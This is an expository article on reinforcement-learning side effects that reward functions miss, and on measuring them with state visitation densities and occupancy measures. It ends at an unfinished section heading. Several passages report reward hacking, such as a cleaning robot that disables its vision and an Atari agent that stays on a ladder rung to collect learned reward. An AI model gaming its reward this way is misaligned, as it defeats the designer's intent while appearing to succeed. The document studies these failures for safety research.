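# Side effects that reward functions miss, and measuring them with state visitation densities

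## What a side effect is and why rewards ignore it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer writes the reward to represent a task, for example by giving a point for each delivered box. While doing the task, the agent may also change things in its surroundings that the reward doesn't count. Researchers call these changes side effects. The agent's score can't reveal them because it is the same whether or not they happen. One way to look for them is to measure the agent's state visitation density, which is the share of its time it spends in each situation.

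### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path.

The *state* describes the room at one moment: where the robot is, whether it holds the box, and whether the vase is whole. In each state the robot takes an *action*, here a step in one of four directions. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of reaching each possible next state from a given state and action. For instance, a step onto the vase's square always leads to a state in which the vase is broken. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. In this example, the reward is 1 when the box arrives at the far side and 0 otherwise. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function.

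"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state description, which must include every aspect of the past that affects the future.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning consists in changing the policy so that it collects more reward over time. Most work in the field measures "more reward over time" by the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

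G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. A reward of 1 on every step forever then adds up to a return of 10, as Santana (2025) calculates in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*.

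Suppose the straight route through the vase takes five steps and the route around it takes seven. On the straight route, the agent gets its single reward on step five, for a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. On the detour, it gets the same reward on step seven, for a return of 0.9⁶, or about 0.531. The best policy for this reward therefore breaks the vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) tests agents on a small grid with this design, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a vase on the shortest path.

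A designer who has thought of the vase can easily fix the reward by adding a penalty for breaking it. If the vase breaks on the third step and the designer subtracts c points at that moment, the straight route is worth 0.656 − 0.81c, so the detour is worth more once c exceeds about 0.154. A smaller penalty doesn't change which route is better, so the designer also has to get its size roughly right. But this fix doesn't protect anything in the room that the designer didn't think of.

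### Why the reward is indifferent

Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot could break a vase, short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that a designer can hardly list every such disruption and set a penalty for it in advance. They argue more generally that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the other aspects.

The reward function is literally indifferent to the vase, because it assigns the same reward to two states that differ only in whether the vase is whole. Any two trajectories in which the box moves in the same way therefore have the same return, whatever happens to the vase. This means that even a tiny advantage for the task is enough to determine the choice. In the example above, the advantage was two steps saved out of seven, but saving a hundredth of a step would have led to the same result.

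Ignoring side effects matters because, as Amodei and colleagues expect, they are bad on average. They push the world away from a status quo that may reflect what people want, such as a vase standing where someone put it. Some side effects can be neutral or even welcome, but the argument seems right for homes, offices and roads.

Even careful designers can leave side effects out of a reward because they are thinking about the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into two parts: one for the task, and one for how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task. Designers build an agent to do a task, so they readily think of what belongs in the first part. The second part would have to cover everything else that can happen. Standard advice on writing rewards also favors the first part.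 According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the reward signal should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". This is good advice for chess, where a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and lose the game. But side effects very often depend on how the agent does the task, so a reward that follows this advice can miss them.

Test environments can measure this gap. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small grid-based tests, gives the agent a visible reward R and then scores it on a performance function R\*, which also counts safety and which the agent never observes. In one test, a box stands between the agent and its goal. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses, an agent that pushes the box straight down leaves it permanently stuck in a corner, with R = 45 and R\* = 35. An agent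 that takes a detour and pushes the box sideways gets 43 on both. The first agent scores two points higher on R but eight points lower on R\*, so ranking the two policies by R puts the wrong one first. The people who built the grid could write down R\* because they knew where the damage would be, but nobody has that function for a real room.

### What counts as a side effect

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes, that is a side effect, because the robot could easily have gone around the vase. Breaking eggs is not a side effect when a robot is cooking an omelette, because the omelette requires it.

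The two examples differ in whether the task could have been done without the damage, not in whether the damage is permanent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that both acts are irreversible. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid the omelette, however large the reward for making it. Whether an act is a side effect therefore depends on the task. Breaking eggs is a side effect, for example, if the robot was only supposed to wipe the counter.

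The reward function alone doesn't determine whether an effect is "unnecessary". In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the vase example, the agent's objective is to get from one point to another "as quickly as possible". Read literally, that objective requires breaking the vase, since every other route is slower. Breaking it is unnecessary only if the task is what the designer had in mind (get across the room reasonably fast) and the formal objective is a rough version of that. To apply the definition, someone has to say what the task was and how much delay is acceptable.

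The definition also does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A robot that tidies a shelf on its way past has caused a side effect, because its task did not need that change. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna doubted that a measure of impact could be useful without any information about what people care about.

Lindner and colleagues narrow the subject further, to side effects that are tied to the reward function. These are the side effects that would remain even if an oracle could find an optimal policy for the reward as written. The broken vase is one of them, because the best policy for the box-carrying reward goes straight through it. More training or a better learning algorithm will not prevent the breakage, and will only make it more consistent.

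This restriction excludes some cases that other authors count as side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes autonomous cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles and stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. The cars didn't know that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. The paper classifies this as a negative side effect, but an optimal policy for a correct model of the street would have edged forward, so the fault was in the model rather than the reward.

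Accidents during training are excluded for a similar reason. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something disastrous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. This can happen even under a flawless reward function, because the robot has not yet learned what outlets do. This problem is called safe exploration, and the damage should stop once the agent has learned. The fully trained robot, however, still hits the vase every time, although a beginner may miss it by luck.

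The line between side effects and *reward hacking* is less clear. Amodei and colleagues define reward hacking as finding an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts its intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might switch off its own vision. A useful test is whether the agent did the task. The box still reaches the far side of the room despite the damage to the vase, whereas the office stays dirty when the cleaning robot switches off its vision.

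Some papers use these terms more broadly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies "reward hacking" to any undesirable outcome of optimising a misspecified objective. The agent optimises a *proxy reward*, which only approximates what the designer wants. In this usage, a policy hacks the reward whenever it raises the proxy in a way that lowers the true reward, so breaking the vase counts. Lindner and colleagues instead broaden "side effect" to include exploiting a loophole in a video game. The narrower sense is more useful for measurement, because when the side effect is something like a broken vase, the agent has still genuinely completed its task and nobody has a reason to look further.

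### Three ways for a reward to miss a side effect

The most common failure is that the designer leaves something out of the reward. The designer could have noticed the vase and added a term for it, but didn't. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but which drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. Even when designers include an item, they must decide how large its penalty should be. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) repeat an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar cost on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork.

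Leaving something people value out of a reward function can lead an agent to reduce it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people value, all of which draw on limited resources, and an agent whose objective covers only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This is because the agent can lower any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to increase one that its objective covers.

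Their illustration is a system that recommends content, with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and well-being of the community) whose squares may add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only the first two and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum is about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others, for a total of about 14.1. The result depends heavily on the assumption that all the attributes compete for the same resources. A vase in a far corner of the room competes with nothing and will probably survive. Where the assumption holds, as it plausibly does for users' attention, optimization steadily pushes the omitted attributes down.

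A designer can also know exactly what behaviour is wanted and find that no fixed reward function expresses it. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that every goal has a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues tested that assumption for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each type, but they proved that each type also includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further classes, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

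Requirements about side effects are hard to express as rewards when they concern a whole pattern of behaviour. Suppose the robot can cross the building by either of two corridors, and the owner wants it to use them equally so that neither carpet wears out. If the state records only the robot's position, no per-step reward makes an even split strictly better than both always using the first corridor and always using the second.

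The remaining failure is in the state description. A reward function takes states and actions, so if the state does not record whether the vase is whole, no reward function on those states can penalise breaking it. This is easy to overlook because such a description can be adequate for the task. If a broken vase neither blocks the robot nor affects the delivery, omitting the vase's condition preserves the Markov property, because the positions of the robot and the box are still enough to predict everything the task depends on.

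Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and locked into it. If the robot's sensors give the same reading for hair and dust, its designer could not have attached a penalty for pulling hair to anything it recorded. They distinguish this from the case of a robot that registers the scratch it made on a wall but has no information that scratches are unwelcome. There, the reward omits the scratch, and a designer can fix it by adding a penalty. Preventing the hair accident requires a better sensor or a richer state description, and until the robot has one, a record of how often it visits each state will miss the accident too.

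## How visitation densities show what the return hides

The return summarizes an agent's behavior in one number, while a state visitation density records how often the agent visits each state. A side effect that leaves the return unchanged can still change the density at many states.

### Counting discounted time

Let sₜ be the state at step t, counting from t = 0. A policy's *state visitation density* is

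d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Step t has weight γᵗ, the same weight its reward has in the return. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes the densities of all states add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step accounts for 0.1 of the total, the second for 0.09 and the third for 0.081.

If the run stopped with probability 1 − γ at every step, including the first, d(s) would be the probability that the agent was in s when the run stopped. With γ = 0.9, such a run would last ten steps on average, so the density mostly describes the near future.

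The *occupancy measure* splits the density of each state among the actions that the agent takes there:

μ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. Adding up μ(s,a) over all the actions gives d(s) again.

Some authors leave out the factor 1 − γ. Their densities then add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so a density of 5 means half of the agent's discounted time in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

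An agent can't spend its time just anywhere, because it has to get to a state before it can be in it. The *flow equation* expresses this:

d(s) = (1 − γ) η(s) + γ Σ μ(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′), summed over all pairs of s′ and a′

η(s) is the probability that a run starts in s, and P(s|s′,a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The first term is the density from runs that begin in s. The second is the density that flows in from other states (or from s itself, if the agent stays put), multiplied by γ because it arrives one step later.

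Every density obeys this equation. *Learning Density-Based Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that, conversely, any non-negative μ that satisfies the flow equation is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is μ(s,a) divided by the total of μ over all actions in s, which is undefined only where the total is zero. Two policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same density, so the density doesn't show what the agent would do in those states.

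### The return as a weighted sum

The return adds up rewards step by step, but one can also group the same terms by state and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the result as

J = Σ μ(s,a) R(s,a), summed over all pairs of s and a

J is the *normalised return*, the expected return multiplied by 1 − γ. It is the average reward over the agent's discounted time. The occupancy measure describes what the agent does, and the reward function weights it.

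A weighted sum loses much of the information in the densities. If a reward function gives the same reward in a group of states, only the group's total density affects the return, so the agent can divide its time within the group in any way without changing the return. A task reward that is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere creates just two groups, and the return equals the share of discounted time the agent spends at the goal, regardless of what else is true of the room during that time.

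The occupancy measure μ, by contrast, is enough to calculate the return for every reward function on the same states and actions. A designer who has μ can calculate a new penalty's effect on the policy's return by multiplication, without running the agent again.

### Two routes with the same return

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes, each two steps long. Once at the goal, it stays there and collects a reward of 1 per step. On route A, the robot's first step takes it into a cell with a vase, which it breaks. Route B goes through a different cell, so the vase stays intact. Both routes earn the same return, unlike in the earlier example, where the detour was longer and breaking the vase therefore earned more.

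If the state records both the robot's position and the condition of the vase, the densities for γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| State | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Start, vase whole | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Middle cell of route A, vase broken | 0.09 | 0 |
| Middle cell of route B, vase whole | 0 | 0.09 |
| Goal, vase broken | 0.81 | 0 |
| Goal, vase whole | 0 | 0.81 |

The flow equation gives these values. The start has density 0.1 because every run begins there and none returns. The middle cell has density 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The goal receives density from the middle cell and from itself, so d = 0.9 × (0.09 + d), which gives d = 0.81.

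Both routes have a normalised return of 0.81, since the reward is 1 per step at the goal and 0 everywhere else. But on route A the robot spends 0.90 of its discounted time in a room with a broken vase, and on route B it spends none. The *total variation distance* is a common measure of this difference, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and here it is 0.90.

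If the state records only the robot's position, the two goal rows merge into one row with 0.81 for both routes, and the routes differ only in which middle cell the robot crosses. The total variation distance falls to 0.09. It would also be 0.09 if the room had never contained a vase, so the density of positions is no evidence that the vase broke.

The size of a side effect in the density depends on when it happens and how long it lasts. If the vase breaks after k steps and stays broken, the share of discounted time with a broken vase is γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, that share is 0.90 for k = 1 and 0.12 for k = 20. With γ = 0.99, it is still 0.82 for k = 20. If someone replaces the vase one step after route A breaks it, the share at γ = 0.9 is only 0.09. These figures measure how much discounted time a change occupies, not how bad it is, so a door that the robot opens on its first step and leaves open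 would also score 0.90.

A realistic room has many more features than one vase. Twenty features with two possible conditions each give over a million combinations, too many to read in a table. Summing the density over all the other features gives the share of time that one feature spends in each condition. Twenty such shares fit on a page, and "vase broken: 0.90" would stand out. According to *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024), discounted counting of visits is enough to estimate the densities for small state spaces, while larger ones need a fitted model.

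Laidlaw and colleagues argue for occupancy measures because they capture the states an agent reaches as well as its actions. Comparing only actions can understate how much two agents differ. The policies for routes A and B can agree on the action in every state except the start, where the robot spends a tenth of its discounted time. Weighting the disagreement by that time gives a difference of 0.10, but the state densities differ by 0.90, because the first choice determines the condition of the vase on all later steps.

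### Starting from the environment

Textbooks usually start with a reward function and look for the policy that maximises it. One can instead start with the visitation densities that an environment allows and add the reward afterwards. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the "dual" view of MDPs and argues that it deserves more prominence. On this view, a reward function and a discount factor only rank the policies that the environment already makes possible, and some policies can tie.

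*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the formal version. It collects into a set the visit distributions of all deterministic policies (those that never randomise) from a given starting state. In its smallest example, the agent starts in state 1, moves to either state 2 or state 3, and stays there forever, so the set has two members. Without the factor 1 − γ, and with γ = 0.9, they are (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9), where each entry counts the discounted visits to one state. These distributions don't depend on the reward function. For any reward function, the best achievable return is the larger of the two sums of visits weighted by reward, so the reward function only determines which of the two members is chosen.

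In the two-route example, the robot can also choose its route at random. If it takes route A with probability p, it spends 0.90p of its discounted time with the vase broken, but its normalised return is 0.81 for every p. On a graph, the densities of these policies lie on a straight line from the density of route B to that of route A.

The set of all achievable occupancy measures is a *convex polytope*, a flat-sided solid whose corners come from deterministic policies. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and maximising it means moving as far as possible in that direction, which always reaches at least one corner. If the direction is at right angles to an edge, as it is to the line between A and B, every policy on that edge has the same return. A tiny change in the reward then tilts the direction and moves the optimum to one end of the edge.

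Before training an agent, a designer could use visitation densities to check which side effects the task reward leaves undetermined. The flow equation and the return are both linear in μ, so linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find the lowest and highest density of any condition among all policies that do the task nearly as well as possible. For a return of 0.81, the density of the broken vase can range from 0 to 0.90, so the task reward doesn't determine whether the agent breaks the vase. The check needs a known and fairly small MDP, so it would work in a test environment but not in most real rooms.

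### When a small error moves the whole density

The same geometry explains how a slightly wrong reward can produce a very bad policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that give credit for a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with reward 0, which is slow to leave;
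- an instrumental goal, with reward −1, which the agent must pass through;
- a terminal goal, with a large reward M, after which the agent always returns to the common state.

The agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, but moving from the instrumental goal always succeeds, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. The paper uses the long-run average reward instead of a discounted return, so the long-run share of time spent in each state takes the place of the visitation density.

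An agent that always moves spends 1/(1 + 2ε) of its time in the common state and ε/(1 + 2ε) in each of the others. With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, these fractions are 15/17, 1/17 and 1/17. The average true reward is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1 per step.

Now suppose the training reward assigns x to the instrumental goal instead of −1 and leaves the other two rewards correct. Always moving earns an average of (x + 20)/17 per step, and staying at the instrumental goal earns x, so staying is better once x exceeds 1.25. At x = 1.2, the optimal agent keeps moving, spends 6% of its time at the instrumental goal, and collects about 1.25 per step in training reward. At x = 1.3, it spends all its time there and collects 1.30. The training reward rises by about 4%, too little to cause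 alarm, but the true reward drops from 1.12 to −1 and the density at the instrumental goal rises from 6% to 100%.

This happens because the agent can collect the terminal goal's reward of 20 on only one step in 17, whereas it can collect x on every step. An error in a state's reward is multiplied by how often the agent visits that state, so an error in a state it can occupy all the time may outweigh a much larger reward that it can rarely collect. The problem gets worse when the agent escapes the common state more slowly. With ε = 1/100 and the same M, any x above about 0.2 is enough to cause it.

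Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state environment. Their training rewards mix the true reward with the *value* of each state, meaning the relative reward that an optimal agent can expect from there on. For any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, the optimal policy for the mixed reward earns −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Such mixtures can easily arise when a program learns a reward from human choices. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. If the learning method treats each choice as a judgment about immediate reward, it assigns reward to the promising position itself. In the extreme case, where people compare single steps from the same state, Marklund and colleagues prove that the method learns the value function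 itself, up to a constant.

The theorem covers only one environment, but the paper identifies two conditions that should cause trouble more widely: some high-reward states are hard to revisit, and some states with high value but poor reward are easy to occupy. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. The agent has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, and finishing ends the game. When researchers trained an agent on a learned reward that gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

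This is reward hacking rather than a side effect, because the agent never completes its task of finishing the level. The visitation density would reveal it just as clearly, since the agent spends nearly all its time on one rung while the learned reward keeps accumulating.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of using visitation densities to measure side effects comes from several works. Some compare the agent's distribution of states with another distribution, and others constrain how often certain states may occur.

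In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues suggest an early form of this comparison. A penalty for changing the environment could compare the future state under the agent's policy with the future state, or the distribution over future states, under a policy that does almost nothing. The suggestion does not use a discounted density, but it doesn't require a list of bad outcomes. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, turns a similar idea into a benchmark score. It calculates the average density of each type of object in each cell of the board, then the *earth-mover distance* between two such patterns, which is the amount of density moved multiplied by how far it moves. An object that ends up one cell away adds little to the score, while a new object adds as much as one moved from very far away. The paper calls the measure somewhat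 ad hoc, but it describes the contents of the world as well as the agent's position, as the two-route example requires.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the agent's occupancy measure with that of a trusted policy and penalise the difference during training. They believe they are the first to study this approach for reward hacking, which they define as a policy raising the proxy reward but doing worse than the trusted policy on the true reward. Such a penalty can also block good changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found many cases in gridworld tests where no penalty weight made the desired policy rank above both the cautious starting policy and the hacking one.

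The other approach starts from requirements on the distribution of states. *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces density functions because the usual value-based formulation typically can't handle such constraints. Zhang and colleagues write that some side effects of policies "cannot be simply represented in terms of rewards" and propose interpreting them through the density function instead.

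Many of the requirements a reward leaves out are about how often something happens. For example, a robot should never run low on power, or should be in its high-efficiency mode 30% of the time, or a team of drones should use two charging stations equally. A state visitation density measures these frequencies directly. A designer could try to enforce the requirements by adding penalties to the reward, but the result is sensitive to the size of the penalties. The designer could instead set a hard limit, but would have to choose it before knowing what is achievable, and a limit that is too strict leaves no solution.

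They therefore leave the rewards alone and use the density to choose among policies that are already acceptable. Their setting has several agents, each with its own reward. An acceptable policy is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a coordinator recommends an action to each agent and no agent can gain by ignoring the recommendation. There are usually many such equilibria, and the method looks for the one whose density comes closest to the requirement. It can handle density and reward together because both are sums over the occupancy measure.

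In one test game, which resembles the vase example, two gamblers jointly choose among three fair games with different stakes. Their expected reward is zero whatever they play, but they are required to avoid the game with the highest stakes. They spent about 1.2% of their discounted time in that game with the density method, compared with 17.7% with a penalty of 1.5 added to the reward. In a second game, at least two of three hunters should stay in their village. Here the penalty led to less time in unwanted states, 0.8% against 14.1% with the density method, but its policy was further from an equilibrium. A hunter could gain up to 0.84 by deviating, compared with 0.04 under the density method. These results are averages over three runs in very small games, so they show that the method can work, but not how well it would do elsewhere.

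In all of these games, the researchers named the unwanted states in advance. The density is therefore a good way to control a side effect that somebody has already thought of, but someone still has to list everything that could go wrong. Avoiding the need for that list requires comparing the density with some other distribution.

Rewards can represent some of these side effects. When the requirement is to avoid certain states, the quantity to minimise is their total density, and a reward of −1 per step in those states penalises exactly that total. Using the density directly still has a practical advantage, because nobody has to balance the penalty against the task. The requirements about frequency and fairness are different. If two charging stations should be used equally, the quantity to minimise is the absolute difference between their densities, which isn't a weighted sum. As with the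 two corridors in the earlier example, no fixed per-step reward makes an even split the single best choice.

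## What no fixed reward function can express

The earlier claim about the two corridors, that no per-step reward makes an even split strictly best, has a short proof. Take a cleaning robot that cleans either the east room or the west room on each trip from its dock, and an owner who wants the trips divided evenly to spare the carpets. Both trips take equally long, and the robot chooses the east room with probability p each time. Its occupancy measure is then a mixture of p parts "always east" and 1 − p parts "always west". Because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, the returns mix in the same proportions:

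J(p) = p J(east) + (1 − p) J(west)

At p = ½, the return is the average of the two one-sided policies' returns, so it can't be larger than both. If a visit to either room earns 1, every value of p gives the same return. If the designer raises the east room's reward to 1.01, always going east becomes the best policy, and the even split's return is halfway between the best and the worst. The even split can therefore tie with the two one-sided policies, but no Markov reward makes it strictly better than both. The same is true of any two policies and any mixture of their occupancy measures.

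### Deterministic policies

The even split needs a robot that chooses at random. Abel and colleagues considered only deterministic policies and still found inexpressible tasks of all three types they studied. In their main definition, a reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same return and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses a ranking of policies if their returns follow the same order. It expresses a ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions, if the discounted rewards along them follow that order.

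One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. Say the robot now cleans both rooms and carries soap and bleach, and the owner wants it to use each product in one room. The return is the value of the product used in the east room plus the value of the product used in the west room. The two acceptable policies (soap in the east and bleach in the west, or the reverse) together use each product once in each room. The two unacceptable policies (soap in both rooms, or bleach in both) do too, so the two pairs have the same total return. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones.

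For a similar reason, no reward function can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the state records only the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that a reward function can single out a set of policies as optimal only if the set consists of every policy that follows some list of permitted actions for each state. No such list can describe the direction task, because whether "up" is acceptable in one square depends on what the agent does in the others. A designer can still express any single deterministic policy, since its list has one action per state. A reward of 0 for the listed actions and −1 for all others makes that policy optimal.

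Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it first computes the visitation density of each acceptable policy and of each other policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. The rewards are the unknowns, and each policy's return is a sum of these unknowns weighted by its densities. The algorithm requires all the acceptable policies to have equal returns and the other policies to have returns lower by at least ε. It then uses linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, the solution is a reward function for the task, and otherwise none exists. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but needs a complete model of the environment.

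They ran this test on small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real designer will run into the problem, but they suggest that inexpressible tasks are not limited to a few contrived cases.

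### Limits, gambles and options

Agents in complex environments usually don't reach the optimal policy, so a reward can mislead them even if its optimum is right. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* therefore counts a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones.

Many tasks have several objectives, each with its own reward, and a rule that combines the returns into one ranking. The paper proves that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the returns. Side effects often call for another rule. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for a trip through a hospital ward where patients are asleep and 0.8 for a trip around it, and the hospital allows at most 30% of trips to go through the ward. The best permitted policy uses the whole 30% and earns 0.86 per trip on average. If the hospital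 replaced the limit with a penalty of c for each trip through the ward, the robot would always go through the ward when c is below 0.2 and never when c is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, all mixtures tie, so no penalty makes 30% the single best choice. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that most problems are easiest to specify with one reward to maximise and others that restrict the policy, as the hospital's limit does.

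Another natural rule is to do the task as well as possible and consider harm only to break ties. In a finite MDP, a small enough penalty for harm produces the right optimal policy. It generally won't rank all policies correctly, because with any fixed weight a large reduction in harm can outweigh a small loss on the task. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how close training gets to the optimum.

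Caution about gambles is also hard to express with a fixed reward function. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the outcome. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. However, there is no second reward function whose return is always the square root of the first one's. For discount factors of at least 0.5, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. A suitable reward may exist in a particular environment that rules out most trajectories, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment.

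The paper also introduces *modal* tasks, which are the most relevant to side effects. In a modal task, the evaluation depends on what the agent could have done as well as what it did. For example, the agent might be required to always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

"Do not remove options" is a modal task, meaning that it depends on what could happen as well as what does. Suppose a robot closes a fire door behind it and never needs to go back through. In one building the door has a handle on both sides, and in another it locks. If the state records only that the door is closed, the robot passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both buildings, so any given reward function on those states and actions gives the same return in both. But the robot removed an option only in the building where the door locks. The buildings differ in their transition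 probabilities, which determine what would happen if someone tried the door, and a Markov reward doesn't depend on those.

If a designer knows that the door locks, they can penalise closing it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that for any modal task and any one environment, some Markov reward ranks the policies correctly. But no single reward does so in every environment, unless the task's dependence on the transition probabilities makes no real difference. Similarly, Abel and colleagues found that some tasks of the types they studied can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, but not by the same function in all of them. This is a serious restriction, because people mostly use reinforcement learning in environments that nobody has fully modelled.

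Visitation densities don't solve this problem, because the robot's density is the same in both buildings and so no function of the density can tell the buildings apart. Impact measures based on reachability or attainable utility can, because they take the transition probabilities into account.

### Functions of the density

The even split, like the equal use of two charging stations, is easy to state as a function of the density. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramani, Williams and colleagues, compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. Such functions, which the paper treats as numerical functions of the occupancy measure, can produce every ranking that eleven of the other 16 can, including every ranking from Markov rewards.

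One advantage of a function of the occupancy measure is that it can express a threshold. It can require that a certain course of events has a probability of at least one half and give no extra value to anything above that. Even a reward based on the whole trajectory can't do this, because a bonus for those events keeps raising the return as they become more likely. However, there may be no practical way to optimise an arbitrary function of this kind, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general.

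Subramani and colleagues prove that if two policies act on the present state alone and have the same occupancy measure, they give the same probability to every sequence of events. This is because the occupancy measure determines what the policy does in every state it reaches, and the policy and environment together determine how likely each sequence is. So for these policies, a density doesn't lose information about the order of visits, even though it only adds them up.

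The objection holds for agents with memory. One cleaning robot might flip a coin before every trip to choose between the east and west rooms. A second might flip once, on its first day, and go to the same room forever. A third might flip once and then alternate between the rooms. Each has a one-half chance of visiting the east room on any given trip, so their occupancy measures are identical. But the second robot ruins one carpet, while the others wear both. The occupancy measure also omits whether a robot ever visits the west room after the east room.

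In *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) study this gap between one run and the average over many. For an ordinary reward, averaging the densities of many runs and then computing the return gives the same result as computing each run's return and then averaging. For a nonlinear function of the density, the results can differ. If imbalance is the difference between the two rooms' shares of the trips, the robot that never changes rooms has an imbalance of 0 in the averaged density but 1 in each run. Mutti and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the averaged density is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs over which the agent is judged. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an agent that runs only once, such as a trading strategy or a robot in one particular house.

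A designer can instead apply the function to each run's own density. According to *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025), this captures preferences between single trajectories but reduces the ability to rank policies.

### Rewards that depend on observations

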